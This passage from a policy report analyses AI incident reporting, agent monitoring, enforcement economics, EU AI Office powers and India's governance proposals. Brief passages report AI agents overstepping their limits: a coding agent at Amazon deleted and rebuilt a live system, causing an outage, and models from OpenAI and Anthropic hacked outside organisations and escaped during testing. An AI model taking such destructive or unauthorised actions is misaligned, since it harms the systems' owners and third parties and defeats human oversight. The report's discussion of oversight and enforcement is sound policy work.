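General databases have a particular problem in India, where sector regulators rather than a single AI law are meant to control most risks. *A Federated Architecture for Sector-Led AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2026) argues that incidents with self-driving cars and social media dominate such databases, while telecoms and energy hardly appear. *Incorporating AI incident reporting into telecommunications law and policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a flaw that could give phone users in some areas worse service while the network still passed the operator's standard tests, and journalists would be unlikely to notice it either.

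One proposal for India is a federated system, in which several bodies would keep separate databases that follow one national standard for fields and categories. The Reserve Bank of India would collect reports from lenders, and the telecom regulator or the telecom department's engineering centre would collect them from phone companies. India's AI Safety Institute would keep a database for everything else. The shared standard would let the institute combine the records, with identifying details removed, and pass what it learned to policymakers and companies.

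The design has the usual advantages of working through existing regulators, but Agarwal and Nene concede that it depends on mature ones with enough technical staff. The standard should remove details that identify people but keep the name and version of the underlying model. Otherwise, the institute can't see when one foreign update has caused faults in both lending and hiring.

Neither this system nor the government's planned national AI incident database appears to exist yet. The government recommended the national database in its 2025 AI governance guidelines. In March 2026 the engineering centre was still finalising the national standard, which builds on *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). In June the telecom department proposed changes to a related draft at the UN's telecom agency (ITU, 2026). By early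 December no public record showed either database receiving reports.

Government sources nevertheless say that companies already have to report AI safety incidents, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They probably meant the six-hour reporting rule of CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency. That rule covers attacks on AI systems, but the loan program's falling approval rate involves no attack, so a lender could reasonably conclude it has nothing to report.

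The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* has a useful test for such claims. It covers whether a country has a reporting channel and a legal duty, and also whether officials have published records of specific AI incidents they received or handled. The Reserve Bank could start producing such records before any national database opens by asking lenders for the eight fields in the form above. It could then convert the entries once the standard is final.

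### Monitoring agents

Even a working incident database would record an agent's mistakes only after they had caused harm. The EU's AI Act relies mostly on documents written by the provider: an assessment before release, a monitoring plan, a new assessment after a substantial change, and a report after a serious incident. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this approach assumes a system with clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk. An agent that chooses its own tools and adapts its plans over several weeks may not have either.

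The analysis found other gaps. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk, so most of its duties don't apply to them. The model's developer, the agent's builder and the company that uses it may each hold only part of the relevant information. National authorities and the AI Office may also be unsure which of them should act. The analysis concludes that occasional oversight doesn't equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene in what they do.

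SB 53 has a similar weakness because developers report on their internal use of models only every three months. If a fault starts at a random time, it appears in a quarterly report about 45 days later on average. By then the loan program would have refused about 1,800 people whom the old version would have approved. Weekly figures would cut the average delay to three or four days and the refusals to about 140.

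Even weekly figures are too slow for some agents. Bollinger and colleagues describe how, in December 2025, Amazon's cloud business assigned a coding agent a routine repair. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

A regulator with two examiners can't monitor agents in real time, and giving it constant access to their logs would put applicants' bank data at risk. It can instead require the lender to keep the logs, limit what the agent may do, and stop the agent automatically when it reaches a limit. An examiner can check that the stop works in an hour, using a test account. The lender can report each automatic stop in real use as a near miss, since detecting these stops takes almost no effort.

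Regulators also need to check human supervision. Bollinger and colleagues found that people review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful. An examiner could insert 20 wrong recommendations into a loan officer's ordinary work and count how many the officer corrects. If the officer corrects 16 at first but only nine after six months, the officer's review has probably weakened, and the regulator should treat the program as deciding by itself.

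## Enforcing the rules with few inspectors

A regulator that finds a loan officer approving wrong recommendations has to get the lender to fix the problem. The lender will weigh the cost of better supervision against the likely cost of carrying on as before, and carrying on is usually cheaper when there are few inspectors.

### When a fine deters

Suppose a company gains $5 million by skipping the tests that a rule requires. If the regulator inspects 2% of companies a year and penalizes half of the rule-breakers it inspects, the company has a 1% chance of being fined that year. The fine must then exceed $500 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

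Real caps are far lower. The EU's AI Act limits fines for providers of general-purpose models to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. At 3%, a company with a turnover of $1 billion would pay at most $30 million. Skipping the tests would earn it $5 million and cost it an average of $300,000 in fines.

Raising the cap would help little, because a $500 million fine is half of this company's turnover and few courts would approve that for skipped tests. A more realistic approach is to raise the chance of a penalty and add losses other than the fine. From the third row on, each row of the table keeps the changes in the row above, except that the number of inspectors returns to normal. The sevenfold gain from targeting comes from the earlier questionnaire example and depends on companies answering honestly.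 The other figures are guesses.

| Change | Chance of inspection | Chance that it ends in a penalty | Loss if penalised | Average cost of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 50% | $30 million | $0.3 million |
| Twice as many inspectors | 4% | 50% | $30 million | $0.6 million |
| Targeted inspections | 14% | 50% | $30 million | $2.1 million |
| The company must prove that it complied | 14% | 90% | $30 million | $3.8 million |
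| It also loses $15 million in government contracts | 14% | 90% | $45 million | $5.7 million |

Doubling the number of inspectors is probably the most expensive and least effective option. The regulator can also reduce what a company gains by cheating. If free test sets cut the cost of testing from $5 million to $2 million, targeted inspections alone would be just enough to deter cheating.

### Levers that need few inspectors

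A duty to self-report makes companies responsible for finding their own violations, but it works only if they risk a penalty for staying silent. Suppose a company pays $2 million for a violation it reports and $30 million for one the regulator discovers. With a 1% chance of discovery, staying silent costs $300,000 on average, so the company saves money by not reporting. At 10%, silence costs $3 million on average, so reporting is cheaper. The regulator therefore needs complaints and whistleblowers to make discovery more likely. Companies can also comply by disclosing very little. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions of their training data before the EU began enforcing its rules.

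The law can also make the company prove that it complies. An examiner who would need 15 days to show that the loan program discriminates might need half a day to read its maker's evidence that it doesn't. But honest companies have to pay for this evidence too, and small ones may struggle. The EU puts only part of this burden on companies. The Commission has to find that a provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently before it can impose a fine. But it can also fine a provider for failing to hand over documents or give access to a model, so a company can't protect itself by withholding the evidence.

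Missing paperwork is the easiest violation to prove. According to the European Commission's *Article 83* page, the provider of a high-risk system breaks the rules if it has not registered the system or has no technical documentation. If the provider doesn't correct this, the national authority has to restrict the system or take it off the market. Software could check a register of 10,000 systems for missing documents overnight. Such checks catch careless companies better than dishonest ones, which will file complete but false paperwork. Suspending a system can also hurt people who depend on it, so a hospital may need a grace period that a lender doesn't.

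Publishing the names of violators costs almost nothing. The loan program's maker has only 40 customers, and all of them would read the notice. But being named does little harm to a company without competitors. A mistaken notice could also ruin a small firm, so the regulator should let the company reply first.

Government purchasing conditions like Japan's can carry a financial penalty too. If a ministry holds back 10% of a $3 million contract until the software passes a test, the supplier has $300,000 at stake. That equals the expected cost of a 1% chance of a $30 million fine, and the supplier, rather than the ministry, has to sue to get the money. But officials who badly want the software may overlook a failed test.

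Existing licences give sector regulators similar leverage over lenders, hospitals and phone companies. A threat to close a bank over one faulty program is not credible, because closure would also hurt depositors. A ban on using the program for new loan applications is more credible. But licence conditions don't bind foreign developers or unlicensed lenders.

Liability lets victims help enforce the rules. If a court awarded $500 to each of the 1,200 people whom the loan program wrongly refused in a month, the fault would cost $600,000 a month. But most applicants never learn why a lender refused them, and few would sue over $500. If 5% sued, the cost would drop to $30,000 a month. A law could let one applicant sue on behalf of all of them, but the case might still take years.

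There is little evidence on which of these measures works best on AI companies. *The Solvable Challenge of Air Pollution in India* (Greenstone, Harish and colleagues, 2022) recommends that environmental regulators pilot new rules before expanding them. An AI regulator could do this cheaply, for example by publishing test results for 20 of its 40 lenders, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups a year later.

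### From advice to withdrawal

In graduated enforcement, a regulator starts with advice and moves to harsher measures only if the company doesn't respond. This saves staff time as long as most companies comply early. The table uses invented figures to follow 40 faulty systems, first assuming that companies believe the regulator will eventually withdraw a system, and then assuming that they don't.

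| Step | Staff days per case | Cases if companies believe the threat | Cases if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Written warning | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| Order with a deadline | 10 | 6 | 32 |
| Fine | 30 | 2 | 29 |
| Withdrawal | 60 | 1 | 26 |
| Total staff days | | 252 | 2,862 |

Two examiners have about 420 working days a year between them. They could handle the first caseload and still have time for inspections, but the second would take them nearly seven years. Companies that realize this have even less reason to give in.

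The threat of withdrawal can fail for reasons unrelated to staffing. A minister may protect a system that clinics depend on, a court may suspend the order until it hears an appeal, or a foreign government may retaliate. The United States has threatened tariffs after EU fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A small regulator should therefore choose a final enforcement step that it can carry out. It could require every lender to keep a fallback, such as the previous version of the loan program or enough loan officers to work without it. Suspending the program would then inconvenience the lender without seriously harming borrowers.

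Gujarat's pollution regulator, which also took part in the audit experiment, used its last step, ordering a plant to close, but slowly. The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes one plant's case. The regulator inspected the plant on 5 September 2008 but did not order it to close until 12 January 2009. The plant installed pollution controls 16 days later. After two more inspections, the regulator apparently found these inadequate and issued a second closure order on 22 May. The plant changed its production process within eight days, and the regulator lifted the order on 24 June. For most of those nine and a half months, the plant was waiting for the regulator to act.

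Milder measures seem to have achieved less. The researchers sent some plants a letter reminding them of the emission limits, and it had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. But the letters went out shortly before the final measurements, so plants had little time to respond.

### The inspection experiment in Gujarat

Hiring more inspectors is the obvious remedy for weak enforcement. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what extra inspections achieve, working with the same regulator and 960 industrial plants from August 2009. In the year before, the plants had received an average of about 1.2 inspections, and the regulator had inspected about 40% of them less often than its rules required.

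The researchers randomly chose 480 plants and doubled their rate of inspection, so the regulator could not decide where the extra inspections went. The officials who set penalties did not know which plants had been chosen for extra inspections, so they had no reason to treat those plants differently from the others.

The extra inspections did little to reduce pollution. In one comparison in the supplement, they raised the share of readings within the legal limit by about 2.5 percentage points, from 59.5%, and barely changed average pollution. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. Another comparison found a weak effect on the share of readings below the limit, but no effect on the share below several multiples of it. This suggests that a few plants just over the limit cut their pollution while the dirtiest plants did not.

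Duflo and colleagues think the main problem was poor targeting. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose for itself, and the regulator seldom acted against less extreme ones. Even when a plant's last reading was more than five times the limit, the regulator left it alone about 70% of the time at any given stage of a case, according to estimates in the supplement.

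The researchers then modeled how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to pollute the most might receive ten. In simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

That figure is less certain than the finding that extra random inspections did little, because it comes from a model fitted to the experiment rather than a direct comparison of two groups of plants. It is still a good reason to let experienced inspectors choose most of their targets. An inspector could use that discretion to spare a friend's company, but the estimate is based on the agency's actual choices, so it already includes the effect of any favouritism.

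The result may not carry over to a new AI regulator. Gujarat's regulator had years of records on its plants, while an examiner in the first year of an AI regime may choose targets little better than chance. Examiners should therefore give a written reason for each target they choose and make 20 of every 100 inspections random, as with the questionnaire. If chosen inspections achieve three times as much as random ones, the total effect is only about 13% lower than if examiners chose every target. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator's information on pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI regulator with money for one more post might therefore gain more from hiring someone to analyse complaints and usage data than from hiring another inspector.

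### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU AI Office has the opposite problem to the banking regulator. It supervises so few developers that all the large ones can expect questions, but a bad answer may not lead to a penalty.

Since 2 August 2026 the Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and order changes. These orders can go as far as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The Office may talk to the company first, and the Commission can make the company's promises legally binding instead of punishing it. Lawfare compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often offer remedies to end an investigation. Companies that haven't signed the EU's code of practice, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information.

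Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's employees have, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't record what the testers try. Outside experts may run the tests, but the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

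Before it imposes a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask to see the file. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps take time, so the Commission can also issue urgent orders before it opens proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears, on first review, to have broken the rules.

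The procedure also lets companies like the maker of the loan program complain to the Commission about the developers of the models they rent. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission has to hear the complainant before closing them. But full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

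Even the maximum fine may be too small to deter the largest developers. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion skips a test, releases its model a month earlier and earns an extra €700 million. A fine of 3% of turnover, or €600 million, would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. For such a company, the power to take a model off the market is the stronger deterrent.

### Four months of enforcement

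Before its powers began in August, the European Commission relied on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, but Anthropic had not yet given EU institutions access to Claude Mythos. A spokesperson could promise only that the Commission would get access, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

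The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

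The first hard case concerns the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

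On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information so far and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It isn't clear that the AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute in October, when legal experts questioned the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts disagree, the Office will have little power over a model until its developer releases it, even though some of the worst accidents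 may happen before then.

Four months without a fine does not by itself show that enforcement is weak. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of gaining its powers in 2023. Lawfare notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. The AI Office, however, has less experience and a smaller staff.

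### The postponed duties

The EU has moved more slowly on the rules that would cover the loan program. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for listed uses, which include credit scoring and recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes both groups of systems.

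The duties for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. If the faulty loan program kept refusing 1,200 extra people a month, that would add up to 19,200 extra refusals over the delay. Anti-discrimination law still protects these applicants, but the provider won't yet have to meet the Act's requirements for testing, documentation and monitoring.

The delay happened because the technical standards were not ready and many governments had missed the deadline for naming their authorities. Without it, companies would have had to follow rules that nobody could yet explain or enforce. But it put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage, since their competitors saved money by waiting. More companies may wait before the next deadline as a result.

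### Criticism from both sides

Some critics want the Office to go further. Uuk describes an open letter in which three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to use every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check claims about computing power and test results. In November the Future of Life Institute asked for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information, this time in cases about AI systems rather than models, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

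Critics on the other side think the Office is already stretching the law. Lawyers who dispute its reach over internal research have a reasonable argument, because a broad reading of the law would leave little of the research exemption. Enforcement also risks a trade dispute. Digital Watch expects stricter enforcement against American companies to increase tensions with the United States, and the Commission may avoid the harsher steps if it fears tariffs.

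The letter's point about checking claims is the strongest of these criticisms, because the Office can't penalise a false figure it can't detect. The letter's call to use every step is riskier, because if the Office made the research incidents its first big case and lost, developers would have less reason to fear the next one. A case against a company that withheld documents or supplied misleading ones would be easier to win, since the Office would not have to prove that a model was dangerous. Article 101 allows the full fine of 3% of turnover for such conduct, although Lawfare puts the maximum at 1%.

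## India: what has been proposed and what has been built

India has no AI law. Since 2023 its official bodies have proposed at least five ways to assess AI, from a powerful new authority to software that enforces the rules automatically. The one the government has started to build relies on voluntary measures and existing regulators.

### A large market and uneven enforcement

India has more than 900 million internet users, making it the world's second-largest online market, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. Its generative AI start-ups raised $760 million in the first half of 2024. But about half of the country's ChatGPT users are in ten cities with less than a tenth of its population, according to OpenAI figures reported in Nadkarni's *Notes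 from the Asia-Pacific region*. Officials will learn little from complaints in those cities about how AI affects people elsewhere, such as farmers who speak Odia.

Some Indian regulators have strong enforcement powers. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India barred the American trading firm Jane Street from its markets and ordered it to deposit more than $500 million in alleged illegal gains. Jane Street denied wrongdoing but paid the deposit to regain access. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises banks, imposed 353 penalties in the 2024–25 financial year, averaging only about 1.55 million rupees ($17,000 at an assumed 90 rupees to the dollar). Its power to restrict a bank's business is a much stronger deterrent. In 2024 it stopped Paytm Payments Bank from taking deposits.

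Other regulators are far weaker. In the inspection experiment, Gujarat's pollution regulator took no action against even extreme polluters about 70% of the time. This evidence covers only one agency and is more than 15 years old. Still, a plan that relies on existing regulators will probably protect a bank's customers better than people harmed in a sector with a weaker regulator or none.

### Five designs

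The table compares the five proposals.

| Proposal | Who would assess | With what power | With what staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom regulator, July 2023 | A new statutory authority for AI and data | Binding rules for high-risk uses that directly affect people | Its own, to be recruited |
| Prime minister's economic advisers, January 2024 | A specialist regulator with a national registry of algorithms | Compulsory limits on systems, and liability fixed in advance | Its own experts |
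| Draft government report, January 2025 | A technical secretariat inside the IT ministry, advising a committee of officials | None of its own | Officials on loan and outside experts |
| Government guidelines, November 2025 | A safety institute tests; sector regulators supervise | The regulators' existing powers, and voluntary measures | The regulators' existing staff, and an institute of unstated size |
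| White paper from the Principal Scientific Adviser's office, January 2026 | Largely the developers, through controls built into their systems | No new legal power | No new inspectorate |

The telecom regulator wanted one authority to cover every sector, because the same AI methods are used in all of them. A separate body with members from government, industry and universities would advise it. This was the strongest of the five designs on paper, but also the slowest to build, because it needed a statute and a new workforce.

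The economic advisers described AI as a complex adaptive system, in which many parts react to each other and a small change can have a large, unpredictable effect. If so, an assessor can't list every danger in advance. The advisers therefore borrowed from stock market regulation, since regulators can halt trading without knowing why prices are falling. They proposed partitions to stop a failure in one system from spreading to others, points at which a human must authorise the next step, and rules that settle beforehand who pays for an accident. The regulator would consult the registry to see which algorithms were in use.

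This approach suits a state with few testers, since checking that an off switch works is easier than predicting everything a model might do. But it works best on sudden failures. If a loan program rejected more Odia speakers, that would not trigger the off switch unless someone were measuring approvals by language.

The government briefly tried something stricter. On 1 March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory telling platforms to get its permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry had no statute, published test or examiners to support this requirement. People questioned the advisory's scope and legality, and IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that such advisories are not binding rules in Indian law. The ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later.

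Later designs were more cautious. MeitY published a draft report with six recommendations on 6 January 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI Governance Guidelines Development completed*. The report proposed a technical secretariat to pool expertise for ministries and regulators and keep a record of incidents. It advised against making the secretariat a statutory body at that stage, so that the gaps in existing law could be studied first. The secretariat would have been close to the shared centre described earlier, except that nobody would have had to act on its advice.

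A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the engineering institute IIT Madras, then wrote the final version, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The committee chose to govern how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. An AI Governance Group of senior officials and regulators would coordinate policy, advised by a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and assess risks. Sector regulators would issue and enforce rules, with the finance ministry and the RBI responsible for finance.

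Ravindran and colleagues noted that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to oversee AI, and recommended training. They also asked for "adequate resources" for the institute, but did not specify a number of staff or a budget.

The January 2026 white paper develops the guidelines' "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build a legal requirement into the system itself. India already does this with financial data. Under a system called DEPA, a bank can fetch a customer's records from another institution only with a digital token showing that the customer agreed. The software blocks any request without a token, so no inspector has to look for violations.

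Enforcing rules through software is an attractive answer to a shortage of inspectors, but it works only for rules that software can check. A consent token proves that an applicant agreed to share her bank statements, but not that the lender judged them fairly. Ravindran and colleagues themselves warn that using DEPA for AI training would do little to control a model's effects once training is over. Software could also calculate approval rates for each language every night, but a person would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable and act when it is exceeded.

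Between 2023 and 2026, the proposals moved from a new authority with binding powers towards advice, existing law and software. The later proposals were cheaper and quicker to start, but their results depended heavily on whether the safety institute could test anything and whether regulators would use its findings.

### The bodies that exist

MeitY created the coordinating body on 13 April 2026 under a new name, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). Its ten members include the government's chief economic adviser, the head of the policy think tank NITI Aayog and a representative of the national security council's secretariat. The two-page memorandum that set it up, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), gives it no staff, no budget and no power to inspect or fine anyone.

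The government also changed the design. Ravindran and colleagues had suggested that the Principal Scientific Adviser chair the group and that the RBI and the regulators for securities, telecoms, competition and data protection have seats. Instead, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the group, and no regulator is a member. Nadkarni reports that the omission has raised questions about whether the arrangement is complete. Their absence is a serious weakness because the system depends on regulators for enforcement. The group can still invite regulators to meetings, but they have less influence over the agenda than they would as members.

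One of the group's tasks is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The stated criteria are whether the data, skills and laws are ready and whether workers can adjust, whereas the guidelines called for classifying uses by risk. The loan program could meet all of the group's criteria and still unfairly refuse Odia speakers. The group could fix this by also asking who would be hurt if the system is wrong.

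The expert committee followed within days. It is purely advisory, according to the state broadcaster's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (News On AIR, 2026). MeitY's top civil servant chairs it, and its members include Ravindran and another academic, along with representatives of three industry associations (software, data security and computer hardware).

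### The safety institute

The government told the upper house of parliament in December 2024 that it had consulted academics, companies and others that year about a safety institute (Rajya Sabha, 2024). It announced the institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes the institute as a hub inside the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, with universities and companies as "spokes" that carry out projects.

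More than a year later, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, was still describing tools and frameworks under development. The institute has apparently not published its staff numbers or a list of models it has tested. By comparison, Britain's AISI evaluated more than 30 models in about two years. In October 2026, 20 months after the announcement, the Hindustan Times (2026) ran an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*.

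The budget partly explains this. When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it set aside 10,371.92 crore rupees (103.7 billion rupees, or about $1.15 billion) for five years. The largest items in the parliamentary committee's breakdown are computing and support for Indian models and start-ups.

| Part of the mission | Crore rupees over five years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
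| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The mission budgets about 4.1 crore (41 million) rupees a year for safety, or $450,000, which is a fifth of what it sets aside for overheads. The American testing centre has $10 million a year. If an Indian specialist costs 50 lakh (5 million) rupees a year including overheads, which is a guess, the whole safety budget would pay for eight people, slightly more than the smallest workable team described earlier. But this money also funds outside research on subjects such as deepfake detection and bias. The government set the budget before it announced the institute, and may have added money since.

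The mission has struggled to spend the money it has, so funding is probably not the only obstacle. It spent 19.24 crore rupees in 2024–25, and the government cut the next year's budget from 2,000 crore to 800 crore, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The budget for 2026–27 is 1,000 crore. Even if the mission spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of its five-year budget after three years. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Ecosystem* criticises the mission for pursuing everything at once with limited institutional capacity.

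The institute should have enough computing power. By August 2025 the mission was offering researchers and companies more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates, and testing a mid-sized open-weight model would take only a few of them. The institute mainly needs people who can design the tests and a rule that lets them use the chips without waiting for months.

India also has testers outside the government. In August 2026, Josh Talks AI and AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, launched a platform that tests AI on Indian languages, accents and dialects, as well as safety and Indian legal reasoning (Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts*, 2026). This could fill the gap in local-language testing that the joint international exercises exposed. But nothing requires companies to act on a poor score or regulators to read it.

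India depends on others for access to the most capable models. In July 2026 a senior official said the government was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding weaknesses in important software with its strongest hacking model. India wanted to use it to test its critical digital infrastructure. This would help protect Indian systems but would not be an assessment of the model itself, and the access would last only as long as the US government and Anthropic allowed it.

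### The promised law

In December 2025 the government still preferred to rely on existing laws. By June 2026 Vaishnaw was arguing that the Information Technology Act, passed in 2000, came from a very different world and that India needed a new law (exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*). In early July MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said that existing laws had dealt with the first problems but might not be enough as the risks changed (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 9 July he said that the ministry would begin talks and start drafting (IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*).

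On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation, focused on safety and deepfakes, within a month. He also said that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

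The month passed without a paper. It was still delayed on 6 December, when the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). This explanation is understandable after the previous weeks' alarming news about AI and encryption, but models will keep improving, and waiting for them to settle could delay the paper for years. Because a consultation paper only asks questions, the ministry could publish it now and add a question about the newest models later.

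### Voluntary rules or binding ones

Ravindran and colleagues want companies to begin with voluntary codes, technical standards and self-certification. Regulators would turn some of these into requirements as the industry matures. The government would encourage companies with technical help, public ratings and places in regulatory sandboxes.

The main argument against a broad AI law in India is that the country has more to gain from using AI widely than from restricting it early. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) quotes Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X and describes India as "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". He says a broad law could burden start-ups that only build on foreign models. He has a point, because a start-up with ten employees can't spare one to write compliance reports about a model it didn't make. But a law could be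 narrower, and Mangalwedhe himself wants binding rules for hiring, credit, insurance and public services.

The second argument is that existing law already covers many harms. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake. India also needed no AI law to act against images in which Grok had undressed people. But a lender's unfair refusals are much harder to spot than those images, which everyone could see. Old laws can also have gaps. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, to prevent sex-selective abortion, and the guidelines recommend reviewing that law because AI could reveal the sex from medical images.

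Voluntary measures are also easier to change. A ministry can revise a code in weeks, while parliament may need years to amend a statute, and the ministry can learn from companies' experience with the code which rules are worth making compulsory. But quick changes can waste companies' work. Under the advisory of March 2024, a company that began preparing on 1 March to ask for permission had wasted its effort by the middle of the month. Voluntary measures also produce useful evidence only if somebody collects it, and India's planned incident database isn't yet collecting any.

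The case for binding rules starts from weak compliance. The government's summary of the guidelines, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), acknowledges that current voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that it is unclear how developers and users should share liability. A bank has little reason to volunteer for proper testing if it costs the bank money and its competitors don't do it.

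A statute alone doesn't make audits reliable. Pollution audits in Gujarat were compulsory, and many of the reports were still false. Defenders of voluntary rules could argue from this that India has many binding rules that people ignore. But a regulator needs legal authority to impose the reforms that made the reports more accurate if a company is unwilling, so the example doesn't favour voluntary audits.

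The other main argument concerns conflicts of interest. The guidelines allow companies to certify themselves, sometimes with help from auditors, and a company that pays for its own certificate has the same conflict as Gujarat's mills. Industry associations also advise on the rules their members will have to follow. Excluding them would be a mistake, because they know things that officials don't and they only advise. The expert committee could publish its advice and any dissent so that outsiders can see who asked for what.

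Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of AiEnsured, wants to go much further than Mangalwedhe. He told Business Standard that India needs "an independent regulator with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents and delay the release of frontier models and high-risk systems. He works in AI testing, so he has a stake in making tests compulsory. He points out that a foreign model can bring bias with it, and says testers should check how it handles caste, religion, gender and regional accents.

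The two men agree that rules on uses such as credit should be binding, and the government could start with those without settling the rest. A power to delay frontier models would be harder to use, because the developers are abroad and India for now has few people who could tell whether a delay was justified. Mangalwedhe would keep model developers under voluntary rules until an Indian company trains at the frontier or a system causes systemic harm in India. The second condition is risky because someone would have to detect the harm before the rules became binding.

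### A bank's lending model

Suppose a private Indian bank uses the loan program from the earlier example, and the minority-language applicants are Odia speakers. After the foreign developer's update, the bank wrongly refuses 1,200 more Odia speakers a month.

The RBI can inspect the bank, demand its records and penalise it under ordinary banking law. The gaps concern who must notice the problem, who can explain it and who has authority over the developer.

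| Point in the case | Who could act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The bank starts using the program | The RBI or the safety institute could test it | A duty: the guidelines require nobody outside the bank to test it first |
| The program is due for an AI security audit | An auditor from CERT-In's list | Power: CERT-In's AI audit guidelines name no penalty for skipping it |
| The developer updates its model | The developer could warn its customers | A duty to tell the bank or the RBI |
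| Approvals fall | The bank has the figures | A duty to compare approval rates by language and report a drop |
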